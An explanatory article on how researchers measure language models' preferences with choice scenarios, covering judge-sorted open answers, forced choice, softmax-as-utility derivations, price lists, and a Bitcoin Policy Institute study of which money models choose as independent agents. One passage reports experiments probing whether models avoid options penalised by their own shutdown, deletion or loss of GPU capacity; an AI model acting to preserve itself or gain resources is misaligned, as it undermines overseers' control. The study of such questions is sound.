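# Measuring the preferences of language models with choice scenarios

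## What is a choice experiment on a language model?

A choice experiment on a language model is a test in which a researcher describes a situation to the model, asks for a decision and records what it picks. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The model may be asked which kind of money to hold, which product to buy, how to split a sum with a stranger or which of two gambles to take. Unlike the questions in ordinary tests of a model's ability, these usually have no correct answer. The researcher repeats the test many times, counts the picks and reports the result as the model's preference.

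"Preference" has a narrow meaning here. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) defines it as a model's relative tendency to choose something under a given frame and set of options, not as a stable utility function. A preference in this sense doesn't imply that the model has feelings or lasting goals, and researchers disagree about whether it should be called a preference at all.

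In one such scenario, about savings, the model reads that it is an autonomous AI agent that has earned 100,000 units of value by finishing tasks and must keep this sum for five years without losing purchasing power. It then has to name a single instrument and give its reasons. The scenario comes from *Methodology*, which documents a study by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that works on Bitcoin policy.

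The researchers send the model two pieces of text. In the first, a standing instruction, they tell the model that it operates independently in a digital economy, manages its own computing resources and has no loyalty to any currency. They also list the properties to judge by, including reliability, cost, censorship resistance and long-term value, and forbid disclaimers about being an AI. The second is the savings problem, with no list of answers to pick from. The model replies with an argument in ordinary prose that usually ends in a recommendation.

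Prose is hard to count, so the researchers use a second model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as an LLM judge. It sorts each reply into one of seven categories and returns a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence summary. Choosing the label requires interpretation, though often the choice is easy. If a model argues against Bitcoin and settles on a dollar-pegged token, the judge labels the reply with the token's category. If a model divides the money, the judge labels the reply by the largest share, and the other shares are not counted. If a model answers "gold", the judge classifies the reply under tokenised assets, because its instructions are based on the assumption that software cannot hold metal.

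Each model answers the savings problem nine times under slightly different settings. Repeating this for 28 scenarios and 36 models from six developers gives the 9,072 answers announced in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release, *Study* (2026).

### The working vocabulary

The prompt is everything the researcher sends to the model. Chat models accept it in parts, with standing instructions in the system prompt and the task in the user message. The scenario is the situation described in the prompt, together with the decision the model has to make. The frame is the role, purpose or set of criteria that the prompt gives for the choice, such as "as reliable money" or "as an autonomous agent".

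The ban on disclaimers addresses a practical problem. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that models sometimes reply that an AI cannot make decisions or accept payment, which leaves the researcher with an invalid answer. Only four of the 12 published experiments it reviewed reported how often this happened. Forbidding the disclaimer gives the researcher a usable answer, but it also pushes the model further into the role.

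"Agent" has two meanings. In engineering, an agent is a language model that software connects to tools so that it can click, pay or send messages over many steps. In the savings scenario, the agent is a character in a story. The model writes a reply and the exchange ends; it has no money or units, and no five years pass.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature, $\tau$, sets how random the draw is. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

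$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose only the tokens "A" and "B" have a real chance, and the logit of "A" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "A" about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, it writes "A" every time. A slight leaning can therefore look like certainty at temperature zero, while a count at a high temperature mixes the leaning with noise the researcher added. Repeating a question at temperature zero also adds almost no information. The institute ran the savings problem at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with three random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each. The three answers at zero should be nearly identical, apart from the effects of the small numerical differences between machines that Wang and colleagues mention.

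The savings problem is an example of open-ended elicitation because the model may name anything. The alternative is forced choice, in which the model must pick from a menu of options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use menus of investments. In their introductory example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model must reply with the single letter A or B. Because the answer is one token, no judge has to interpret it, and the researcher can read the logits behind it if the developer has published the model's weights. However, the model cannot say that it would rather have neither.

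The scenarios about money compare a few kinds of instrument:

- Fiat money is state-issued currency and the bank money denominated in it, such as dollars in a deposit account.
- A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a fixed value against a currency, usually the US dollar. USDC and USDT are examples.
- Bitcoin is a digital currency with a capped supply and no issuer, which a network of computers maintains on a shared ledger.
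- A tokenised asset is a digital token that stands for a claim on something else, such as gold, a bond or a share.

How the categories are drawn affects the counts. When a model picks a dollar stablecoin, the institute counts that answer separately from fiat money, even though the coin's value follows the dollar.

### Imitating people, choosing for a user, choosing in its own role

Choice experiments that look alike can measure how well a model imitates people, how it chooses for a user who left the choice open, or what it chooses when the researcher tells it to act for itself.

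*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) uses models to imitate people, so an experiment succeeds if the model's answers resemble theirs. A footnote says that the paper uses models as tools to understand humans and does not study the models' own behaviour. One experiment repeats a question that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues put to Canadians in the 1980s, about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a political identity, from socialist to libertarian, before asking it the question, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination. In left-leaning roles the model always condemned the rise to $20. In conservative and libertarian roles it was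 more tolerant, and larger rises generally drew more condemnation. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim. It compares GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans to learn what people value in income, longevity and working conditions.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested models as shopping assistants in a mock online shop that shows eight products on a page. They told each model that the shopper had stated no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit a typical person. Given the same fitness watches and instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. These choices show what Buchanan and Foster call a default preference, the one a model shows when the instruction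 leaves the trade-off open.

In the savings problem, the model chooses in its own role, or at least in one that the researcher describes as its own, instead of playing a shopper. Its choices therefore have no population to match. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) goes further by attaching consequences to the model itself. The researchers tell the model to maximise its points, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. But picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a cut in its GPU capacity (the processors it runs on), whose severity the researchers vary from 0 to 10. They chose penalties specific to AI systems instead of pain and pleasure because a model may respond to the everyday associations of those words, and they wanted to separate the model's own preferences from repetition of how people talk.

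The experimenter can change who gains from a choice while leaving the decision the same. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) keeps the same gamble and sure amount, both in game tokens, and varies only an added explanation of what the tokens bring. In one version, each token is worth ten dollars to a human recipient. In another, more tokens give the recipient more GPU cores, which improve its ability to do future tasks.

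Confusing these measurements leads to wrong conclusions, as the savings problem shows. Wu had nine models rank eight instruments, from cash and Treasury bills to Bitcoin and real estate. Bitcoin's average rank was 5.01 when the models were asked which instrument is most reliable as money, and 1.20 when the question was framed around an autonomous economic agent. The first question doesn't mention a user, so it isn't a pure case of choosing for someone else. Still, anyone who used the second figure to judge what these models consider sound money would be badly wrong. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* uses answers given in the agent role to forecast that AI agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure, but an agent that pays a firm's suppliers spends the firm's money under the firm's instructions.

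A model can also be made to imitate human choices that it doesn't make by default. Horton and colleagues had four models divide money between two people in games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with human subjects. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the humans. Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfishness, and the other three towards the largest total payoff. When given a persona that cared only about fairness, total payoff or its own share, the models followed it almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues then mixed the personas in proportions fitted to the human results and tried the mixture on new games, where its mean squared error was 0.094, against 0.182 for the models without personas. A close match to human data therefore doesn't show how a model chooses without a persona.

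### Where the method comes from

Economists have long used two methods to find out what people want. They can ask people, which gives a stated preference, or watch what people choose when they have to give something up, which gives a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed the second approach in 1938, and later economists developed tests of whether a set of choices fits any consistent ranking. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a statistical model of how people choose from a set of options, and Buchanan and Foster build directly on his model.

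Laboratory experiments added rules for making choices informative, which Wang and colleagues collected from the standard textbooks. Experimenters pay participants in cash according to their decisions, so careless answers reduce their earnings. Experimenters also do not deceive participants, and they keep the wording neutral. For example, in a 1978 experiment by Charles Plott and Vernon Smith, participants traded a generic commodity so that a taste for fruit or meat could not affect the price.

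Not all of this applies to language models, which have no use for cash. Of the 12 published experiments in Wang and colleagues' review, four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for some tasks only. Three studies used a temperature of 0 and five used a temperature of 1. Neutral wording is limited in studies of money, because they study the identity of the instrument itself. The terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" have also shifted in meaning. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's stated preference as the values it endorses and its revealed preference as the choices it makes in context. In a text-only scenario, the model expresses both in writing and gives up nothing in either case.

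Horton's first draft, in 2023, used GPT-3 and named the approach *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person whom economists endow with resources and preferences and put into situations. Horton argued that a language model could be used the same way, because its training text is full of people discussing what to buy and how to bargain, and its developers train it to respond much as a person would. But the training text also includes the published experiments, so a model may simply repeat a famous result. The current version, from February 2026, replaces GPT-3 with newer models and tests the shovel question in ten other languages and in rewritten forms, including some meant to break the pattern. The broad political ordering held, with small exceptions in the translations.

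Other researchers soon began to study the model itself rather than use it as a stand-in for people. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in similar games. They found that most models favoured equal splits and were more averse to inequality than human participants typically are. When the framing hid the social context, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff.

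### Why anyone wants the measurement

People are starting to hand real decisions to language models. Allouah and colleagues report that in September 2025 OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. Households also ask chatbots what to do with their savings. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Financial Advice* that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead people to hold more diversified equity funds, reduce their share of equities as they age and keep larger savings buffers.

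Buchanan and Foster point out that a person who delegates a decision to an agent cannot list in advance how she would settle every trade-off it will meet. Where her instructions don't cover a trade-off, the model's default applies. They add that once many such agents trade in the same market, the default affects more than the person who delegated.

Instructions still matter a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents that then negotiated for them. The outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed than in negotiations between humans, and they varied with who had written the instructions. In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims "machine fluency". They also warn of a "specification hazard" in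 delegating to a machine.

Choukhmane and colleagues separated the two influences in one case, where GPT-5.2 recommended different equity shares to men and women. Two-thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different prompts. The remaining third appeared when the prompts were identical except for the gender label, so it comes from the model. Supervisors have few ways to detect this. Proposals for "know your agent" rules, modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers, concentrate on who an agent is and what it is permitted to do. Wu objects that an agent can pass such checks without anyone learning which assets it favours.

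## How is an answer to a scenario turned into a measured preference?

A model replies to a scenario in text, and the researcher has to turn many such replies into a measurement. Depending on the format of the question, that measurement can be a share (how often the model picks an option), an order (how it ranks the options) or a strength (how far it favours one option over another). Each format is also prone to its own errors, so two careful studies of the same model can report different preferences.

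### Open answers sorted by a judge

An LLM judge can sort free answers into categories, as in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's savings problem. The measured preference is then the share of answers in a category, such as the percentage that recommend Bitcoin. Because the researcher suggests no options, a model can name a financial instrument that the researcher didn't think of.

The weak point is the judge's sorting of replies. Suppose 60 of 100 replies recommend Bitcoin and 40 recommend a stablecoin, and the judge mislabels one in ten stablecoin replies as Bitcoin. The researcher then counts 64 Bitcoin replies. Collecting more replies reduces random sampling error but not the four-point error from mislabeling.

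The institute relied on a single judge. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, researchers at Rethink Priorities used a more careful procedure to classify the reasoning in models' replies about gambles. Two judge models, both from developers whose models were not under study, read every reply at temperature zero without knowing which model had written it. The researchers accepted a classification only when the two judges agreed substantially.

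The share of replies that recommend Bitcoin also does not measure how strong the preference is, since a reply calling Bitcoin barely better than a stablecoin counts as much as one rejecting every alternative. Pooling replies across models can also hide differences between the models. If half of the models always recommend Bitcoin and the other half never do, the pooled share is 50%, the same as if every model recommended it half the time.

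### Ranking a list

Wu's models ranked eight instruments from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because one reply places every option. The usual summary is the average rank, which has to be compared with the middle of the scale. The ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5, so Bitcoin's average rank of 5.01 as reliable money puts it slightly below the middle of the list.

Ranks don't show how strongly a model prefers one option to another, so the gap between first and second place may be tiny or enormous. Ranks also depend on how the researcher drew up the list. Suppose a model ranks dollar stablecoins first and Bitcoin second. If the researcher splits the stablecoins into USDC and USDT, Bitcoin drops to third, even though the model's preference between Bitcoin and dollar stablecoins hasn't changed.

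A ranking also makes the model look consistent whether or not it is. A ranked list of eight items orders all 28 pairs and can't contradict itself, because the third item is automatically above the fifth. If the researcher had asked about each pair separately, the model might have picked gold over cash, cash over bonds and bonds over gold. The model also writes the list from the top down, so each later entry depends partly on the earlier ones.

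### Choosing between two options

In pairwise forced choice, the model chooses between two options at a time. It answers each question with a letter, and repeating the question gives the share of answers that choose each option.

A model may respond more to an option's letter or position than to its content. Researchers therefore ask each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and combine the results. This removes the bias from the average, but it can also hide it. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in exactly half of the trials, so its combined results look the same as those of a model that finds the two options equally good. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the results for each order separately.

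Researchers can also convert the share from a pairwise choice into a strength of preference, because the way a model produces its one-letter answer has the same mathematical form as a standard economic theory of choice.

### Softmax as a random utility model

In a random utility model, the chooser gives each option a fixed value, adds a random shock to each and takes the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's sampling rule is exactly such a model if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write the total for token $i$ as

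$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\epsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the logit, $\tau$ the temperature and $\epsilon_i$ the shock. The shocks are independent, and each falls below a number $e$ with probability $\exp(-\exp(-e))$.

Token $i$ wins if every rival $j$ has a shock smaller than $\epsilon_i + (u_i-u_j)/\tau$. Hold $\epsilon_i$ fixed for a moment. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that all the rivals fall short is the product of their separate probabilities:

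$$\prod_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-e^{-\epsilon_i}\,e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}\right)$$

Now average this over all the values that $\epsilon_i$ can take, weighting each by the Gumbel density $e^{-\epsilon}\exp(-e^{-\epsilon})$. The second factor of the density has the same form as the term for $j=i$, which is missing from the product. Putting it there lets the sum in the exponent run over all tokens:

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\epsilon}\exp\!\left(-K e^{-\epsilon}\right)d\epsilon, \qquad K=\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

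Substituting $t=e^{-\epsilon}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = 1/K$, and therefore

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax formula that models use to turn logits into probabilities. With only two live options it reduces to

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

so at a temperature of 1 an 80% share corresponds to a logit gap of about 1.4.

Economists who study people can't observe the fixed values, so they infer them from choices by making an assumption about the random noise. In a language model, the fixed values are numbers that a computer can record. Noise enters only when the software draws a token, and the researcher controls the amount with the temperature setting.

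The proof concerns the sampling rule, so it covers every token a model ever writes, including the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon" in an answer about geography. On its own it can't show that the logits of "A" and "B" measure how good the options are. Buchanan and Foster say as much: they treat the consistency that a real utility would need as a separate matter and test six conditions for it. To get from logits to values they assume that

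$$u_i=\kappa V_i+\zeta$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of the option, $\kappa$ is the number of logits per unit of value, and $\zeta$ is a shift common to all tokens in a prompt, which cancels when options are compared. The assumption that $\kappa$ stays the same from one menu to the next can fail.

### Working through a choice of portfolios

In Buchanan and Foster's menus, each portfolio has a mean return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They give it the value

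$$V=\mu-\beta R, \qquad R=\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

A chooser with $\beta=0$ cares only about the mean return, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Take their introductory menu, with returns written as fractions:

- Portfolio A returns 5% with a deviation of 10%, so $R_A=0.01+0.0025=0.0125$.
- Portfolio B returns 12% with a deviation of 20%, so $R_B=0.04+0.0144=0.0544$.

The chooser is indifferent when $0.05-0.0125\beta=0.12-0.0544\beta$, which gives $\beta=0.07/0.0419\approx1.67$. Anyone with a smaller $\beta$ prefers B, and anyone with a larger one prefers A.

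Suppose a model has $\beta=1$. Then $V_A=0.0375$ and $V_B=0.0656$, so B is ahead by 0.0281. With a scale of $\kappa=50$, the logit gap is about 1.4, and at a temperature of 1 the model picks B about 80% of the time. With $\kappa=5$, it would pick B only about 54% of the time, although its attitude to risk would be the same. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 with $\kappa=50$ also changes the share, from about 80% to 94%, without changing the model's attitude to risk. Shares from studies that used different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

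One menu can't separate the attitude to risk from the scale. A chooser who ignores risk altogether ($\beta=0$) and has a scale of 20 also picks B 80% of the time. The researcher needs many menus in which return and risk vary independently. Buchanan and Foster built a grid of 170 portfolios and drew 680 menus from it for the models with published weights, leaving out menus in which one portfolio was better on both counts. Software runs the model once on each menu and records the logits of the two letters, adding together variants such as an "A" with a space before it. An ordinary regression then explains the logit gap by the differences between the portfolios:

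$$u_A-u_B=\alpha+\theta_1(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\theta_2(R_A-R_B)+\text{error}$$

The estimates are $\hat\kappa=\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\beta=-\hat\theta_2/\hat\theta_1$. Temperature appears nowhere, because the software reads the logits before any token is drawn.

The constant $\alpha$ is any bonus that the label "A" adds regardless of the option it is attached to. Buchanan and Foster remove it by running each menu a second time with the labels exchanged. Suppose the bonus is 0.8 logits and the 12% portfolio is worth 1.4 logits more than the other. When that portfolio has the label B, the gap between A and B is $0.8-1.4=-0.6$, and the model picks the portfolio 65% of the time. When it has the label A, the gap is $0.8+1.4=2.2$, and the model picks it 90% of the time. Subtracting the first gap from the second and halving the result gives 1.4, the portfolio's advantage without the label bonus. A researcher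 who used only one order would report 65% or 90% instead of the 80% that the content alone gives.

Buchanan and Foster's published estimates are for returns measured in percentage points, not fractions. In those units, the indifference point of 1.67 becomes 0.0167 and a scale of 50 becomes 0.5. Their estimates of $\beta$ for twelve models range from about 0.003 to 0.011, so the formula predicts that all twelve would lean towards the 12% portfolio in this menu.

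They also checked the estimator on a model whose preference they had set. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, towards $\beta=0.0001$ and another towards $\beta=0.0045$, then measured both on menus not used in training. The estimator returned 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close to their targets, but the printed standard errors put the targets slightly outside the 95% intervals, although the paper states that they are inside. The check shows that the method recovers a preference of this mathematical form when a model has one, but not that a model's default preference, before such training, has this form.

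One-token answers are also harder to interpret when a model writes out an argument first. The letter's logits then mostly reflect the conclusion the model has just written, so a huge gap between "A" and "B" need not mean a strong preference. Buchanan and Foster used models without a reasoning stage and describe what they measured as the preference a model has before it reasons.

### When the developer hides the logits

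Researchers can't record every logit of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they ask the same question many times and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster gave each closed model 400 menus in both orders and repeated each query 20 times at a temperature of 1.

They then used maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values under which the observed counts are most probable. For menu $j$, the predicted probability of choosing A is

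$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left[-(\gamma_1\Delta\mu_j+\gamma_2\Delta R_j)\right]}$$

where $\Delta$ again means A minus B. (The version they ran also includes a constant for the pull of the label.) If the model chose A in $Y_j$ of $n_j$ valid answers, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_j\left[Y_j\ln p_j+(n_j-Y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

Suppose a model picks portfolio B in 16 of 20 answers to the menu above. With $\kappa=50$, a $\beta$ of 1 predicts that the model picks B 80% of the time, which matches the observed share. A $\beta$ of 1.5 predicts 59%, which makes a count of 16 less than a seventh as likely. The estimator compares values of $\beta$ this way across all menus together, which again lets it distinguish the effect of $\beta$ from that of the scale.

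In this version, $\gamma_1=\kappa/\tau$ and $\gamma_2=-\kappa\beta/\tau$. Dividing $\gamma_2$ by $\gamma_1$ cancels both the scale $\kappa$ and the temperature $\tau$, so the researcher can estimate $\beta$ as $\hat\beta=-\hat\gamma_2/\hat\gamma_1$ without knowing the temperature. They do need the temperature to recover the scale.

Counting answers loses information about strong preferences. With a logit gap of 5, the model picks the better option 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 10, it does so almost always. Twenty answers will usually be unanimous in both cases, but the logits would show that one gap is twice the other. Counts are most informative for menus near the point of indifference, where a small change in value changes the count.

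Invalid answers are another problem. Buchanan and Foster drop them from the counts and report their frequency separately. Dropping them does little harm if they are rare. But if a model refuses mainly when it would have taken the risky option, the remaining answers make it look cautious. The Rethink Priorities researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so often.

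### Fitting many pairs to one scale

A formula can value a portfolio from its two numbers, but most outcomes don't have such numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare outcomes each described in a sentence, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, repeated the question and recorded the proportion of answers for each outcome.

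Their list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 possible pairs. They ask about only some of these, using a procedure that picks each new pair by how much information its answer is likely to add. They report that this works better than random selection for the same number of queries.

They then fit a Thurstonian model, an older relative of McFadden's that uses normally distributed noise in place of Gumbel noise. Every outcome gets its own average utility $m$ and its own variance $v$. To predict how often the model prefers $x$ to $y$, the researchers divide the distance between the two averages by the combined spread:

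$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The predicted share is $\Phi(d)$, the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $d$. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded proportions.

An example with three outcomes shows what the fit tests. Suppose a model prefers $x$ to $y$ in 84% of answers and $y$ to $z$ in 84%. If each variance is 0.5, the square root in the formula equals 1, and since $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$, the averages could be 2, 1 and 0. The model should then prefer $x$ to $z$ in $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%, of answers. If the actual figure is near 98%, the three averages summarise all the choices well. If it is 60%, no set of averages and variances can fit, because under the formula, preferring $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ in 84% of answers each implies preferring $x$ to $z$ in at least 84%.

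A good fit thus means that one set of values accounts for choices the model made in separate conversations. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improves as models get larger, and they interpret this as evidence of coherent preferences and an emerging value system. The coherence is a real finding, since random answers or widespread cycles would not fit well. Calling it a value system takes further argument, because a model could produce a well-ordered scale by reproducing how favourably its training text describes each outcome. A differently worded question might also produce a different scale that fits just as well.

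If a list contains many pairs in which one outcome is plainly better, a fitted scale will predict most choices correctly even when the model answers the close comparisons almost at random. High overall accuracy is then weak evidence about the model's preference in any particular close pair.

The numbers have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every average changes none of the predicted probabilities. A negative utility therefore means only that the outcome ranks below others on the list, not that the model would rather avoid it.

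### Price lists and certainty equivalents

A price list measures the strength of a preference in the units of the thing on offer. The researcher asks the model to choose between a fixed gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. The amount at which the model switches between them is the certainty equivalent.

In the basic version in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, which is worth 10 tokens on average. (These are points in a game, not pieces of text.) The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and should assess which option is better for itself. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and the researchers put each of the 11 choices to the model 50 times. They then fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the share of sure choices,

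$$P(\text{sure}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x)}}$$

and read off the amount at which it crosses 50%, which is $-b_0/b_1$.

This example uses three invented choosers. Two are risk-neutral and differ only in what they do when the sure amount equals the gamble's average. The third is cautious and switches gradually.

| Sure amount | Neutral, takes the sure 10 | Neutral, gambles at 10 | Cautious and gradual |
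|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% sure | 0% sure | 12% sure |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Certainty equivalent | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8 |

The cautious chooser accepts 8 sure tokens in place of a gamble worth 10 on average, so its risk premium is 2 tokens, or 20%. The neutral choosers should score 10, but on this grid each switches abruptly between two neighbouring amounts, and the curve crosses 50% halfway between them. The way a chooser breaks a tie therefore moves the result by one token.

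This explains why the researchers describe GPT-5.6, which has a certainty equivalent of 9.49, as perfectly risk neutral. A risk-neutral chooser that takes the sure amount at the tie would get this score, but so would a slightly cautious one with a true switching point of 9.2, as long as it switched sharply. In another of the paper's token experiments, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 9.02 to 9.98, nearly the full distance between two steps.

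Spacing the sure amounts further apart makes the problem much worse. If the list offers only 5, 10 and 15 tokens, a risk-neutral chooser that breaks the tie by taking the sure 10 appears to switch at 7.5, which looks like a risk premium of 25%. For gambles over dollars, the researchers used 41 sure amounts spaced at 2.5% of the gamble's average, so how a tie is treated can shift the result by only about 1.25%. The range of the list also limits the estimate. If the list starts at 5 tokens, a model that would accept 3 takes the sure amount every time, and the estimate stops at 5.

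The steepness of the curve shows how abruptly a chooser switches between options. The cautious chooser above goes from picking the sure option 25% of the time to picking it 75% of the time over a range of about 2.2 tokens. People usually switch gradually like this, whereas most frontier models switch from one option to the other within a single step.

The fitting formula returns a number even when a model has no switching point. In one condition, the Rethink Priorities researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, that it was choosing for another AI system and that the tokens determined how strongly that system would be steered towards helpful behaviour. The estimate for Qwen3-8B shifted by about 4 tokens, the largest shift in the experiment. But the model's choices went back and forth as the sure amount rose, so the researchers discarded the estimate. They also discard cases where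 a model fails the obvious choices at the ends of the list, since it has probably not followed the task.

Premiums are hard to compare across gambles because a narrow range of payoffs limits how large the premium can be. A gamble between 8 and 12 tokens also averages 10, but nobody sensible would accept less than 8 in its place, so its premium can't exceed 20%. To compare narrow and wide gambles, the researchers record the switching point on a scale from 0 at the worst payoff to 1 at the best, with 0.5 as neutral. A certainty equivalent of 8 for the gamble between 0 and 20 becomes 0.4, as does one of 9.6 for the gamble between 8 and 12.

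A chooser may take the sure amount because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for the larger prize. Even a precise certainty equivalent combines these two reasons, and the paper doesn't separate them.

### What repetition can't replace

Researchers often report thousands of answers, and the total can overstate the evidence. Repeating a prompt with new random seeds samples again from the same probabilities. Changing the temperature makes those probabilities more or less even, but Buchanan and Foster point out that it only rescales the same underlying values and is no substitute for new menus.

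The Bitcoin Policy Institute collected 252 answers per model, nine for each of 28 scenarios. Suppose a model picks Bitcoin half the time on average, but that rate varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Treating the 252 answers as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Accounting for the variation between scenarios raises it to 6.2. Repeating the same 28 scenarios indefinitely would reduce it only to 5.7, while doubling the number of scenarios, still with nine answers each, would reduce it to 4.4. These figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, but the researchers wrote them.

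*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measures two kinds of stability separately. Sampling stability is how little the certainty equivalent changes when the researchers repeat the same prompt. Perturbation stability is how little it changes when they alter details that shouldn't matter, using 37 rewritten versions of the prompt and 31 versions that added one sentence or none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the spread between repetitions was below 0.04 tokens, so the researchers learned little more from 50 answers than from the first few.

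A model that makes the same choice when a prompt is reworded may still choose differently in a new situation. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral in the token gamble, and rewording the prompts barely changed that. When the researchers changed the tokens to dollars and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million, the model began to prefer sure amounts about 8% below that average over the gamble.

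## Which forms of money do models choose when told they are independent agents?

Models mostly chose Bitcoin for saving and stablecoins for spending in a study that the Bitcoin Policy Institute released on March 3, 2026. Luke Danielian, Conner Brown, Ken Egan and David Zell used 28 scenarios to test which money a model would use if it ran its own affairs. In one scenario, an agent must preserve 100,000 units of value for five years. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, later cited the result in a paper on payments by AI agents. BlackRock added that the figures came from simulated responses and not from observed agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why BlackRock Thinks AI Agents Could Run On Stablecoins And Bitcoin*.

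The Bitcoin Policy Institute has an interest in the outcome. It describes itself as a nonpartisan research organisation, while Asianet Newsable calls it a Bitcoin advocacy group. In August 2026 it announced research into which messages make Americans more receptive to Bitcoin (*New National Survey Identifies the Bitcoin Messages That Resonate With Everyday Americans*, 2026), and its head of research offered the findings as guidance for "Bitcoiners" on how to communicate. Before founding the institute, Zell led education and advocacy at BTC Inc, and Brown led work on Bitcoin policy for Senator Lummis. None of this makes the counts wrong, but it is a good reason to examine the study's design, and the researchers published enough of it to make that possible.

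### What the models chose

The scenarios cover four functions of money, with seven scenarios for each. Some concern storing value over years, and others the unit of account, in which an agent sets prices and keeps its books. The rest concern everyday payments (money as a medium of exchange) and settlement, the final discharge of an obligation, as in a cross-border or irreversible transfer. With 36 models, three temperatures and three random seeds, this gives 2,268 answers for each function. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted all 9,072, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute reports these shares:

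| Answer | All | Storing value | Unit of account | Payments | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 48.3% | 79.1% | 47.0% | 36.0% | 30.9% |
| Stablecoins | 33.2% | 6.7% | 29.5% | 53.2% | 43.4% |
| Fiat and bank money | 8.9% | 6.0% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 4.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Tokenised assets | 1.1% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy or computing units | 0.9% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
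| Unclassified | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 7.8% |

Bitcoin was the most common answer for 22 of the 36 models, and no model chose fiat money most often. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, GPT-5 Mini chose Bitcoin in 17% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91%.

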